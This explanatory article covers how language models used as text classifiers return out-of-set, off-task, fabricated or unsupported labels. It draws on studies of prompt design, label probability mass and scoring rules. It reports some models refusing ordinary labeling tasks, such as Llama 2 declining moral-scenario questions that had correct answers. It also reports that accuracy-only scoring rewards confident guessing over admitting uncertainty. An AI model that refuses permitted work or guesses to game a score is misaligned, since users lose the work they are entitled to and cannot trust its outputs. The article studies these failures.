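# Hallucinated and off-task outputs from large language models used as text classifiers

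## How a language model labels text and the ways its output fails

Text classification assigns each text in a collection to a category from a fixed list, called the label set. Banks use it to sort customer messages by topic, news sites to flag abusive comments, and hospitals to attach diagnosis codes to patient notes. Automating this used to require training a program on many correctly labeled texts. That step is optional with a large language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The user describes the categories in ordinary language and asks the model to choose one.

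A language model generates text, and ordinary generation does not restrict that text to the label set. The model may return a category outside the set, reply to the customer, or refuse. It may also return a permitted label that the message does not support, an error that cannot be detected from the output alone.

### One slot per category, or one token at a time

A conventional classifier cannot invent a category, because its output layer has no place for one. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) gives the standard design. An encoder turns the text into a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. A matrix $W$, with one row for each label and $d$ columns, turns that vector into one score per label, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

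$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$$

With three labels, the matrix has three rows and the output is three numbers. The software picks the label with the largest number, so the answer may be badly wrong, but it is always one of the three labels. The basic design also has no option for withholding a label, so even a blank page gets one.

A language model chooses among tokens, the words and fragments of words from which it builds all its text. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and whatever it has written so far. It adds one token to the answer and repeats the process until it produces a special token that marks the end. For an answer $y$ made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and an input $x$, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

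$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

This procedure can produce many strings besides the permitted labels. One test in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) uses a five-point sentiment scale on which "very positive" and "very negative" share their first token. The model therefore chooses between these opposite labels only at the second step, where it can also produce "very good", which is not on the list.

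The user has some control over how the model picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which makes the output nearly repeatable. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A low sampling temperature concentrates those probabilities on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads them out. Cook and Song used greedy decoding for most of their comparisons, and sampled ten answers per text at a temperature of 0.5 for the one method that needed varied answers.

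The prompt is the text that the user sends to the model. It contains the instructions, the message to label and usually the label set. A zero-shot prompt has no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a handful of texts with their correct labels. *GenCLS++* (2025) used one, three or five examples, picked at random from the training data.

A program called a parser then searches the response for a permitted label. The parser in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) cut off anything that followed the word "explanation", then searched the remaining text for the strings on the label list. Cook and Song search for the longest labels first, because a search for "positive" also matches "very positive".

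*Beyond Generative Decoding* (Wen and Tan, 2026) compares two ways of getting a rating from the same model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which scored the sentiment of video clips from −3 to +3. In one version, a small output layer computed the rating directly from the model's internal state. In the other, the model wrote the rating as text and a parser extracted the number. Only the written version could produce an answer that wasn't a rating, and without task training it did so about 2.8% of the time. The task calls for a number rather than a category, but a classifier that writes its labels as text can fail in the same way.

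### Five failures on one customer message

Suppose a support desk receives this message: "It still hasn't gone through. Can you sort this out?" The prompt asks the model to reply with only a label, either *billing*, *delivery* or *technical*. From the message alone, "it" could be a payment, a change of delivery address or a password reset. Here are five responses a model might give.

| Response | Failure | Does a parser notice? |
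|---|---|---|
| Answer: **Billing** (most likely) | Format drift | A strict parser rejects it; a lenient one reads *billing* |
| account problem | Out-of-set label | Yes, since nothing matches the list |
| Sorry about that! What is your order number? | Off-task output | Yes, since it contains no label |
| billing, because the customer mentions a "declined card" | Fabricated content | It may reject the extra words, but it does not check the quotation |
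| billing | Unsupported label | No |

In format drift, the mildest of these failures, the response contains a permitted label but departs from the requested form. Whether that matters depends on the parser. Cook and Song found their models adding bullet points, markdown formatting and the word "Answer:". When response length is limited, drift can prevent the label from appearing at all. *Linguistic Intelligence in Large Language Models for Telecommunications* (2024) capped responses at three new tokens to get a one-word label. Two of the four models began some answers with phrases such as "Based on the" and reached the cap before giving a label.

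An out-of-set label is an answer that names a category or code not in the label set. Some out-of-set labels are close to valid ones. Atreja and colleagues show PaLM2, a Google model, answering "negative" on a scale that offered "very negative" and "somewhat negative", so there is no way to tell which of the two applies. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave Polish labels to 14 Polish texts, although the prompt listed only English labels. Translating those answers might have made them usable.

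Some labels that a model invents describe the text better than any label on the list. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) gave several models scanned documents that belonged to none of sixteen categories, with "none of the above" as a seventeenth option. Mistral 7B, a small open model, often wrote its own label instead, such as "legal_document". Larson and Leach counted those answers as successful detections, which seems right for their purpose, though a company's database would have no field for them.

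Output is off-task when the model does something other than label the text. In the study that produced the Polish labels, GPT-4o returned a request for more input in eight cases where the text was very short or was a question. Atreja and colleagues report refusals from PaLM2 on news headlines. They also print the response "Mike Pence is a hypocrite," which Falcon7b, a small open model, gave when prompted to classify the stance of one tweet towards another.

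A parser catches such responses only if they contain no label. If the off-task reply in the table were "I can help with billing questions! What is your order number?", a simple string search would find exactly one permitted label and record *billing*. It would do the same with the out-of-set answer "billing address change". Answers that mix options also cause errors. *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) treats a response as invalid when it contains no option or more than one. Its examples include "1. sometimes", which joins the number of one option to the wording of another.

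Fabricated content is invented material anywhere in the response, such as a code that does not exist, a quotation absent from the text, or a made-up fact in the explanation. It overlaps with the other failures, since an invented code given as the answer is also an out-of-set label. Software can catch such a code by looking it up. An invented quotation beside a permitted label is harder to catch, because a parser that looks only for the label ignores the rest of the response. For example, if a model labels a message *billing* and quotes a line about a declined card that the message does not contain, the parser accepts the label, and a human reader may later take the quotation as evidence.

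The remaining output, the bare word "billing", is an unsupported label, meaning a permitted label given to a text that does not contain enough to justify it or that fits no label at all. Even a strict parser cannot catch this error, because the output has a valid form. Software that rules out free text does not prevent it either. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) tested nine "decision models", which take a text, a question and a list of options and return one of the options, with a probability for each. These models cannot refuse, chat or invent a category, but when a customer's request matched none of the listed intents, eight of the nine chose the "no intent" option in at most 27% of cases and assigned some intent to the rest.

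### How an unsupported label differs from a mistake

If the message had been "You charged my card twice" and the model had answered *delivery*, that would be an ordinary misclassification, because the text makes the correct label clear. "It still hasn't gone through" doesn't give enough information to choose a label, so perhaps the only correct response is to decline. Distinguishing the two cases requires reading the message as well as the output.

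Researchers who sort errors by hand make some of these distinctions. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), a test of language models on political science categories, separates "non-compliance" (an invented label, or several labels at once) from cases where the model returned one valid label but misjudged the text. It also has separate categories for faulty reference answers and for problems in the text itself. A plain accuracy score misses these distinctions because it only compares each output with one reference answer.

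An unsupported label is scored as correct if it matches the reference answer. Suppose the person who labelled the support desk's test data also had to choose one of the three labels, and guessed *billing*. The model is then scored as correct if it outputs *billing* and wrong if it outputs *delivery*, although both labels are equally unsupported. Accuracy on such a data set therefore doesn't measure how often a model assigns unsupported labels. To measure that, testers have to know which texts are ambiguous or fit no label.

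### What people mean by "hallucination"

Many authors use "hallucination" for several of these failures. *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (2024) calls a predicted label outside the label set "the notorious hallucination problem". *When Do LLMs Help With Node Classification?* (2025) reports a "hallucination rate" that counts every output with an invalid label or unexpected content. That rate combines out-of-set labels, off-task output and any format drift that the parser can't read, but it excludes unsupported labels.

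Definitions of hallucination from outside classification differ from this usage. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, separates output that conflicts with the input from output that conflicts with the model's training data. The invented "declined card" belongs to the first kind. *HalluLens* also describes a widely cited survey that counts inconsistency with the instructions as hallucination, which, read literally, would include a stray "Answer:".

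Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose reserving "hallucination" for confident incorrect responses, which would exclude any response that admits uncertainty. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so. The proposal clarifies the term for question answering. It fits the support desk less well because it requires a correct answer to compare the response with, and the ambiguous message has none.

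*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that the field has too many definitions of the term. It asks anyone who uses it to specify what counts as true for the task, which part of that the model can see, and how to resolve conflicts between sources. For the support desk, the natural source of truth is the message and the descriptions of the three labels. The false quotation then counts as a hallucination, but the question about the order number does not, because it asserts nothing. A classifier's "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows which outputs it counts.

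### Compliance rate and the choice of denominator

A response is a valid output if the software can read exactly one permitted label from it, or a permitted combination of labels where the task allows several. The compliance rate is the share of responses that are valid, and the invalid output rate is the share that are invalid.

Atreja and colleagues measured compliance in nearly this sense. When their prompt asked for a numerical score for each label instead of a label, they also required the scores to sum to 1, within 0.01. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports 86.2% compliance on a scale with eleven classes, where the model produced correct JSON, a standard data format, but the eleven weights often failed to sum to 1. A compliance rate therefore depends on the task's requirements and the parser's tolerance as well as the model. It also doesn't measure whether the labels are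 correct, so a model that answered "billing" to every message in the queue would have a compliance rate of 100%.

Invalid outputs raise an awkward question for anyone who reports accuracy. Take 1,000 texts, of which 100 receive invalid responses, and suppose that 810 of the other 900 labels are right. Leave the invalid responses out and accuracy is 810/900, or 90%. Count them as wrong and it is 810/1,000, or 81%. The two figures are linked by a simple product:

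$$\text{accuracy over all texts} = \text{compliance rate} \times \text{accuracy over valid outputs}$$

If a model returns valid labels for 900 of 1,000 texts and 810 of those labels are right, its accuracy is 90% when only valid labels count and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% when all texts count. The higher figure measures how reliable a label is when the model returns a valid one, and the lower figure is the share of all texts labeled correctly. The choice between them can reverse a ranking. A second model that returns valid labels for all 1,000 texts and gets 860 right scores 86% by either method, so it ranks below the first model when only valid labels count and above it when all texts count.

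Some published studies exclude invalid outputs, and others count them as errors. Atreja and colleagues computed accuracy on compliant outputs only. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also excludes invalid outputs, which made up 1.51% of its total, and cautions against judging a model that seldom gives a readable answer by its agreement score alone. *TIPS* (2026) counts invalid predictions as errors and reports the share of valid predictions separately.

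Some papers treat invalid answers differently from one measure to another. Cook and Song score an unreadable answer as wrong, but when they draw ten answers to estimate confidence, they discard the unreadable ones, so if two are unreadable they divide by eight. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), which tests models on multiple-choice questions with the valid option removed, counts invalid responses as incorrect in its ordinary accuracy score but leaves them out of its abstention rate.

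A third practice is to assign a label to each invalid output. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (2023) replaced every out-of-set answer with the most common class for the task, and *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* gave its few failures the negative class to keep its prompts comparable. In the worked example, if the most common class was right for 40 of the 100 unreadable cases, accuracy would be 85%, and the results would not show that any outputs had been invalid.

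The convention for counting unreadable output matters more when a model produces more of it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) recomputed the error rates of seven models with unreadable judgments counted as positive, counted as negative, or dropped. The largest change was about six percentage points, and five of the models changed by less than two. The failures were concentrated in the smallest model, which gave unreadable output in 23% of its ratings. Larson and Leach found a similar imbalance in their main test, which used three prompts on 38,377 documents. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave an unreadable answer to at least one prompt on 9 of the documents, and Mistral 7B did so on 2,771. Removing the unreadable answers raised Mistral's accuracy by roughly three points.

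Dropping the failures can also change which texts remain in the sample. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to label news comments for toxicity and excluded 198 discussion threads in which the model had answered at least one comment without choosing an option. Human raters had called 9% of the comments in those threads toxic, compared with 7.5% in the remaining sample.

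## Why a text generator leaves the list of labels

A language model gives some probability to each permitted label and some to other strings. How often the output is invalid depends mostly on how much probability goes to those other strings, but also on the decoding method and the parser.

### Label mass

The probability of a label is the product of its token probabilities, including the probability of the token that ends the response. Suppose a model has a 0.60 probability of starting its answer with "very", then a 0.95 probability of continuing with "negative", and then a 0.99 probability of stopping. The probability of the label "very negative" is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.56. Without the last factor, the product would also include the probability of longer responses such as "very negative about the ending".

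The label mass is the sum of these probabilities over all permitted labels. For a label set $L$ and a text $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{y \in L} p(y \mid x)$$

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) studies $M(x)$, the total probability a model gives to the valid answers, in multiple-choice tests. The remainder, $1 - M(x)$, goes to every other string. Its size is what matters in practice, because it is never exactly zero: softmax gives every token a positive probability. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that a model that gives every string a positive probability must have some chance of producing a false one, and the same reasoning applies to invalid labels.

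Suppose a model has to label film reviews as *positive* or *negative*. The table shows hypothetical probabilities for a clear review and an ambiguous one.

| Response | "I loved every minute of it." | "It was exactly what I expected." |
|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.980 | 0.46 |
| negative | 0.010 | 0.34 |
| **Label mass** | **0.990** | **0.80** |
| mixed | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| It depends... | 0.001 | 0.04 |
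| A request for context | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.006 | 0.02 |

If the software samples one response per review at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the parser accepts only the bare label, each review has a chance of $1 - M(x)$ of an invalid response. The expected number of invalid responses in a collection is the sum of those chances. For 10,000 reviews, of which 9,000 are like the first and 1,000 are like the second:

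$$9{,}000 \times 0.01 + 1{,}000 \times 0.20 = 90 + 200 = 290$$

The invalid output rate is 2.9%. Ambiguous reviews make up a tenth of the collection but more than two-thirds of the failures, so a researcher who drops invalid outputs before computing accuracy would mostly drop ambiguous reviews.

A lower temperature reduces the number of invalid responses. At 0.5, the software squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If each row of the table begins with a different token, the ambiguous reviews then produce about 37 invalid responses instead of 200, and the clear reviews produce almost none.

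Greedy decoding produces no invalid responses in this example, because "positive" is the most probable first token for both reviews. But it labels all 1,000 ambiguous reviews *positive*, although the model gave that label a probability of only 0.46. All 1,000 labels are unsupported, whereas sampling would have produced about 800 unsupported labels and 200 invalid responses.

Greedy decoding can also fail on a text for which sampling would often return a label. Suppose that for a vaguer review the model gives *positive* a probability of 0.28 and *negative* 0.27, and gives 0.10 each to "I can't tell", "I need more context" and "I would have to see the rest". Either label is more probable than any of these sentences, but all three sentences begin with "I", so that token has a probability of 0.30 and greedy decoding picks it every time. Sampling would return a label in 55% of attempts. *Stability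 Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in Llama models, which split the fact-checking label SUPPORTS into three tokens and REFUTES into two. In rare cases, the most probable first token belonged to one label while the other label was more probable as a whole.

### What competes with the labels

Some of the lost probability goes to other ways of writing the right answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option on the list is "whirlpool bath", but a language model is more likely to write "bathtub", which means nearly the same thing and takes probability away from the listed option. In another example, the question is which nation in North America is the most populous. GPT-3 assigns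 a higher probability to "USA" than to "Canada", but ranks "U.S. of A." below "Canada" because few people write the country's name that way.

At the support desk, *billing* would compete with "payments", "Billing" and "payment issue". If the model writes its answer freely, it may return one of these instead of the label. If the software compares the probabilities of the three labels directly, the output is always a permitted label, but *billing* may lose to a label with fewer synonyms. Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when synonyms cannot change the winner of such a comparison. If the top label has a probability of 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, only 0.10 is left for other strings. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, that label would reach only 0.45. In general, the winner is safe when

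$$1 - M(x) < p(\text{top label}) - p(\text{second label})$$

The clear film review passes this test because 0.01 is less than 0.97, but the ambiguous one fails because 0.20 is more than 0.12.

Software can add up the probabilities of a label's variants if it has a list of them. *System1-Arena* (2026), which tests models as classifiers, adds the probability of "Yes" to that of "yes", and the probability of "No" to that of "no". A complete list of synonyms for a label like *billing* is much harder to write.

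Listing the labels in the prompt shifts probability from other outputs to the labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models, including several versions of GPT-3, on exam questions. When the prompt contained neither the question nor the answer choices, the choices received almost no probability. Showing the choices alone raised their average share of the probability to 67%. Adding the question raised that share by only three more percentage points but increased accuracy by about twelve. So listing the choices mostly keeps the model's output among them, and the question helps it choose the right one. However, putting more probability on the choices doesn't guarantee better answers. Two of the six models were most accurate with the prompt that gave the choices the least probability.

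Chat models also put words before the answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models multiple-choice questions and compared the option whose letter was most likely as the first token with the option the model chose in its written response. On opinion-survey questions, the two differed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and in 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Both refusals and openings such as "Sure" contributed to the differences. An opening like "Sure" lowers the label mass, but a lenient parser can still find the label later in the response, in which case $1 - M(x)$ overstates the invalid output rate.

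Refusals come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training teaches the model to be helpful in conversation and to decline some requests, which makes responses that are unusable for classification more likely. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the smallest Llama 2 model refused up to 51.4% of the opinion questions, while the largest refused fewer than 10%. The smallest also refused every question in an exam category about moral scenarios, although those questions had correct answers. These models are old, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The demands of conversation and classification still conflict, because a request for more context may be the best reply to an unclear customer message but is an invalid output when the software expects a label.

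A model may also respond to the text instead of labelling it, for example when the text is a request such as "Can you sort this out?" Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, gave six models 2,000 inputs that contained questions, problems or instructions, and asked them to rewrite, proofread, translate or change the style of each input. When the input was a passage followed by a question about it, the models did the assigned task in only 5.1% of cases on average. In most of the failures, they answered the question. When the input was a mathematical problem, they did the assigned task in 73.8% of cases. Even when told to treat any question in the input as plain text, Llama 3.1 70B correctly translated only 13% of the passages with questions.

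None of those tasks was classification, and most of the passages were much longer than a customer message. GPT-4o's success rate in translation fell from 31% for passages averaging 362 tokens to 2% for passages of about 3,000. Failures may therefore be less common with short messages, although Hwang and colleagues still found them in most cases at the shortest length they tried.

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, tested how models handle stray remarks of the kind that editors leave in documents, such as "(revise this paragraph)". Each text contained three remarks, and a response passed only if it completed the task, ignored all three and kept the right format. In the Qwen3 family, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest model to 38% for the largest. These rates cover all thirteen tasks in the study's pool, one of which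 was intent classification.

To explain the decline, Su and colleagues compared the perplexity of correct responses with that of distracted responses, which had followed the remarks. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, per token, under a given model. The distracted responses had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones under the smallest model, but only 1.30 times under a model with 32 billion parameters, so the larger model assigned them a higher probability relative to the correct ones. However, the largest Qwen3 model had written the distracted responses, so part of the change may just reflect a similarity in style between the larger models of one family.

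### Ambiguous texts and missing knowledge

Researchers often divide a model's uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or randomness in the input. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) contrasts an ambiguous question, "Who won the championship in 2024?", with a well-defined question about an obscure fact. More training data could teach the model the obscure fact, but not which championship the user had in mind.

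In classification, ambiguity is usually a bigger problem than missing knowledge. The prompt contains the text and normally the label set, so the model seldom has to recall a fact. Cook and Song make this argument about their test data, which cover topics, customer intents, sentiment and fact-checking. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) studies whether models know enough to answer a question. It uses factual and mathematical questions with clear-cut answers and treats any remaining ambiguity as negligible. That assumption would be unsafe for classifying customer messages.

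The argument is weaker when the labels require knowledge. A model that assigns diagnosis codes must have learned what each code means, unless the prompt includes the definitions. Local conventions are harder to assign to either of the two kinds. For example, a support desk may have a rule that failed payments always count as *billing*. Its staff would then find the message "The page froze when I tried to pay" clear, while a model that has never seen the rule could reasonably choose *technical*. Stating the rule in one extra sentence of the prompt would settle the matter. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division into two kinds "too crude" for language models, and cases like this one support that view.

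Ambiguity also doesn't have to lower the label mass. A model might give *positive* and *negative* 0.50 each, for a label mass of 1, or it might settle on one reading. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that common uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the models got wrong, because the models picked an interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. A classifier that did this would give nearly all its probability to one unsupported label. The 0.80 in the table is therefore an assumption about the effect of ambiguity, and some evidence from question answering is against it.

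A model's probabilities can be spread out even when the text is unambiguous. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains that a model can have the information needed to answer and still divide its probability among several correct phrasings. The probabilities can also be spread out because the model lacks that information.

### Why tests reward a guess

A model that can't tell which label is right could decline to choose. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. On this account,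 developers who optimize models for such tests are training them to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the concern to reward models, which score responses during training and may favor long, confident answers over accurate ones.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. The expected score of a guess is then

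$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$, so the penalty makes $t$ a confidence threshold. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a guess is worthwhile only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the threshold in their instructions.

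Suppose a support-desk model gives *billing* a 50% chance of being the reference answer for "It still hasn't gone through." Under ordinary accuracy scoring, answering *billing* has an expected score of 0.5, while "can't tell" scores 0. With the threshold at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering *billing* has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, and the model should abstain.

However, for an ambiguous message, $p$ is the probability that the label matches the reference answer, not the probability that the answer is true, as it is for a question about someone's birthday. If the reference answer is itself a guess, accuracy scoring rewards the model for predicting how people guess.

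Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response, so it does not cover cases where the right answer depends on something else. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The support message has the same problem, because only the customer knows what "it" refers to. The argument about incentives still holds, because it needs only a scoring rule and the probability the model assigns to each answer earning the point.

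The other half of their theory, about errors that arise in initial training, carries over less well to classification. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, it predicts that a model fresh from that training will have an error rate at least about as high as the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. A message that arrives in the prompt has no equivalent of this fraction. For multiple-choice questions with $C$ options, one of their theorems sets a minimum error rate of $2(1 - 1/C)$ times the lowest error rate that models of the same type could achieve at separating correct responses from incorrect ones by applying a cutoff to the probability they assign each response. For three labels, the factor is 4/3. The theorem requires exactly one correct option, though, so it applies to "You charged my card twice" but not to a message that fits several labels or none.

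Accuracy scoring should also make invalid outputs rarer. "Mixed" and "it depends" earn nothing when they are not in the label set, so a model that maximizes its score will always choose a permitted label, even when the text doesn't support one. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) state that hallucination is less frequent in tasks such as sentiment analysis, where the model selects from fixed options and has less room to fabricate. That is plausible for invented content, but the incentive to guess would encourage unsupported labels. Training for conversation has the opposite effect to accuracy scoring and better explains requests for context and replies such as "it depends."

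Adding "none of these" to the label set changes the incentive, because that option can be the reference answer and earn a point. Under accuracy scoring, the model should choose it whenever it is the label most likely to be the reference answer. If almost no test texts carry that label, guessing another label will still usually score better. Experiments are needed to find out whether models respond to such an option or to a stated penalty.

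The theory also doesn't establish how often models leave the label set. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper of the same name, calls the work "entirely theoretical". The probabilities in the film review example are invented, and very different ones would fit the theory equally well. With an average label mass of 0.9999, sampling would produce about one invalid response in 10,000 texts, and with an average of 0.80 it would produce about 2,000. Researchers can compute label mass directly if they can read all of a model's token probabilities. Commercial models often provide only some of these or none. When *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) appeared, ChatGPT gave probabilities for at most five candidate tokens and Gemini gave none. For such models, the practical way to find the rate is to label many texts and count the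 invalid responses.

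## Experiments that vary the prompt and the model

A high number of invalid outputs may be due to the model, the prompt or the parser, and the count alone doesn't show which. Experiments can help separate these causes by testing several models on the same texts with several prompts. The fullest such experiment used models from 2023, so the differences it found between prompts are more useful now than its rates of invalid output.

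### Sixteen prompts and three models

Atreja and colleagues varied whether the prompt defined the labels, whether it asked for one label or a numerical score for each label, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it used the full wording or a version about half as long. All combinations of these four two-way choices make 16 prompts.

They ran all sixteen prompts on three tasks. The first was judging whether each of 3,480 social media comments was toxic. The second was classifying how one tweet responded to another (support, deny, query or comment) in 1,675 pairs about rumors. The third was assigning one of nine "frames", such as politics or mental health, to each of 1,301 news headlines. A fourth task, rating the sentiment of 2,210 film review excerpts on five levels, had only eight prompts because no published definitions of the levels existed. ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5-turbo version),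 PaLM2 and Falcon7b each did every task, producing 362,928 annotations in total.

The table gives the compliance rates for prompts that asked for a label and prompts that asked for scores, each averaged over the other prompt features.

| Model | Toxicity (2 labels) | Sentiment (5) | Rumor stance (4) | News frames (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, label | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| ChatGPT, scores | 99.7% | 98.1% | 99.6% | 88.4% |
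| PaLM2, label | 99.6% | 77.0% | 97.4% | 19.1% |
| PaLM2, scores | 99.7% | 92.6% | 74.0% | 22.1% |
| Falcon7b, label | 87.1% | 83.2% | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Falcon7b, scores | 88.4% | 40.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% |

Asking for scores lowered compliance most for Falcon7b, from 71.85% to 16.81% on rumor stance. Part of the drop comes from the stricter requirement that the scores add up to 1. Models often gave every label the same score, or gave scores that added up to more than 1. A later model also had this problem. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, compliance was 100% on all four data sets when the model predicted individual annotators' labels, compared with the 86.2% reported earlier for weights.

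PaLM2 showed the opposite effect on sentiment, with compliance rising by about 15 percentage points when the prompt asked for scores instead of a label. When asked for a label, it sometimes gave the out-of-set answer "negative" mentioned earlier, but it was more likely to write out the levels as the prompt gave them when asked for scores.

The effects of the other features were just as hard to predict. Shortening the prompt raised PaLM2's compliance on rumor stance from 74% to 97% but lowered it on sentiment from 96% to 74%. Adding definitions to the news-frame prompt raised ChatGPT's compliance from 90% to 99% but lowered Falcon7b's from 65% to 38% and PaLM2's from 40.43% to 0.73%. Atreja and colleagues suggest that a prompt with many definitions is harder to follow. That may explain Falcon7b's result, but PaLM2 failed mostly by refusing the task, which doesn't look like confusion over long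 instructions.

PaLM2's results on news frames also show how misleading it can be to compute accuracy only on compliant outputs, as this study did. By that measure, adding definitions improved PaLM2's accuracy from 62% to 76%, but the 76% is based on under 1% of the responses (about 76 of 10,408). Multiplying each accuracy by its compliance rate gives the share of all headlines labeled correctly, which is roughly 25% without definitions and 0.6% with them. Atreja and colleagues mention the tiny sample in a footnote.

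Falcon7b's valid labels were often wrong. On rumor stance, it complied with most prompts that asked for a label, but only about 7% of its compliant answers were correct. Human annotators had labeled 84% of the pairs "comment", so always answering "comment" would have beaten all three models.

Asking for an explanation usually left compliance the same or improved it. Falcon7b's compliance rose by 21 percentage points on rumor stance and 25 on news frames. The request also changed which labels the models chose. ChatGPT labeled 19.68% of the film review excerpts neutral when it gave no explanation and 54.37% when it gave one, compared with 18% in the human labels. Its accuracy fell from 46% to 36%, while its compliance fell only from 99.95% to 98.17%. A researcher who checked only for invalid outputs would have seen little of this change and might have published a very different estimate of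 public opinion.

### Do worked examples cause failures?

None of those sixteen prompts contained worked examples, which many guides recommend. Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, report that examples made failures 38 times as common. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to sort 900 election-related texts into six types of manipulation: discrediting, emotion, polarization, impersonation, conspiracy and trolling. The model had to answer with a category, a colon and a brief explanation.

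The experiment used three prompts. The zero-shot prompt defined the categories briefly. The few-shot prompt added two labeled examples for each category, and the "in-context" prompt had formal definitions, guiding questions and one worked example per category. Each prompt ran six times on every text at a temperature of 1. If none of the six responses was valid, the text counted as "Inconclusive". That happened to 13 texts (1.4%) with the zero-shot prompt, 44 (4.9%) with the in-context prompt and 476 (52.9%) with the few-shot prompt.

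Madhavan and colleagues then sorted the failures by hand into seven categories. All 13 zero-shot failures were "no response", and the same 13 texts failed the same way under the other two prompts.

| Category | Example | Few-shot | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | "No response" six times, for a text about "BLM-antifa thugs" | 13 | 13 |
| Parsing error | "Classification: None" and "Not Applicable", for praise of innovation in Tennessee | 337 | 0 |
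| Incomplete input | A reply that "[NAME] you too!" contains too little information | 7 | 2 |
| Misclassification | Five of six answers were *Discrediting*, but the final result was "Inconclusive" | 34 | 10 |
| False positive | A rule about filming inside a building, which fits no category | 29 | 3 |
| Neutral content | A funding announcement that some answers labeled *Impersonation* | 40 | 8 |
| Contradictory explanations | A thank-you message, labeled *Emotion* in some answers and *Trolling* in others | 16 | 8 |
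| **Total** | | **476** | **44** |

The 38-fold figure is slightly too high. Dividing 476 by 13 gives 36.6, and only the rounded percentages (52.9 and 1.4) give 38. A bigger concern is that the 476 failures include answers that may not deserve to count as failures. The largest group, parsing errors, includes answers such as "Classification: Conspiracy", which the parser rejected because of the extra word but a more tolerant one would have read. The same group includes "None" and "This text does not contain any manipulation", which are arguably the best answers to an innocuous text when the label set has no option for one. The paper doesn't give separate counts for these two kinds of answer. Without any parsing errors, the few-shot prompt would have failed on 139 texts, or 15.4%.

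The last four rows of the table, which hold 119 of the few-shot failures, raise another doubt. Under the stated rule, a text is inconclusive only if no response was valid, yet in the misclassification example five of the six answers agreed on a permitted category. Either those answers also broke the required form or the software combined the six runs differently. If all 119 failures and all parsing errors contained a usable label, only 20 texts (2.2%) would still count as failures. This assumption is extreme, given answers like "None", but it shows how much the headline failure rate depends on the parser and the voting rule.

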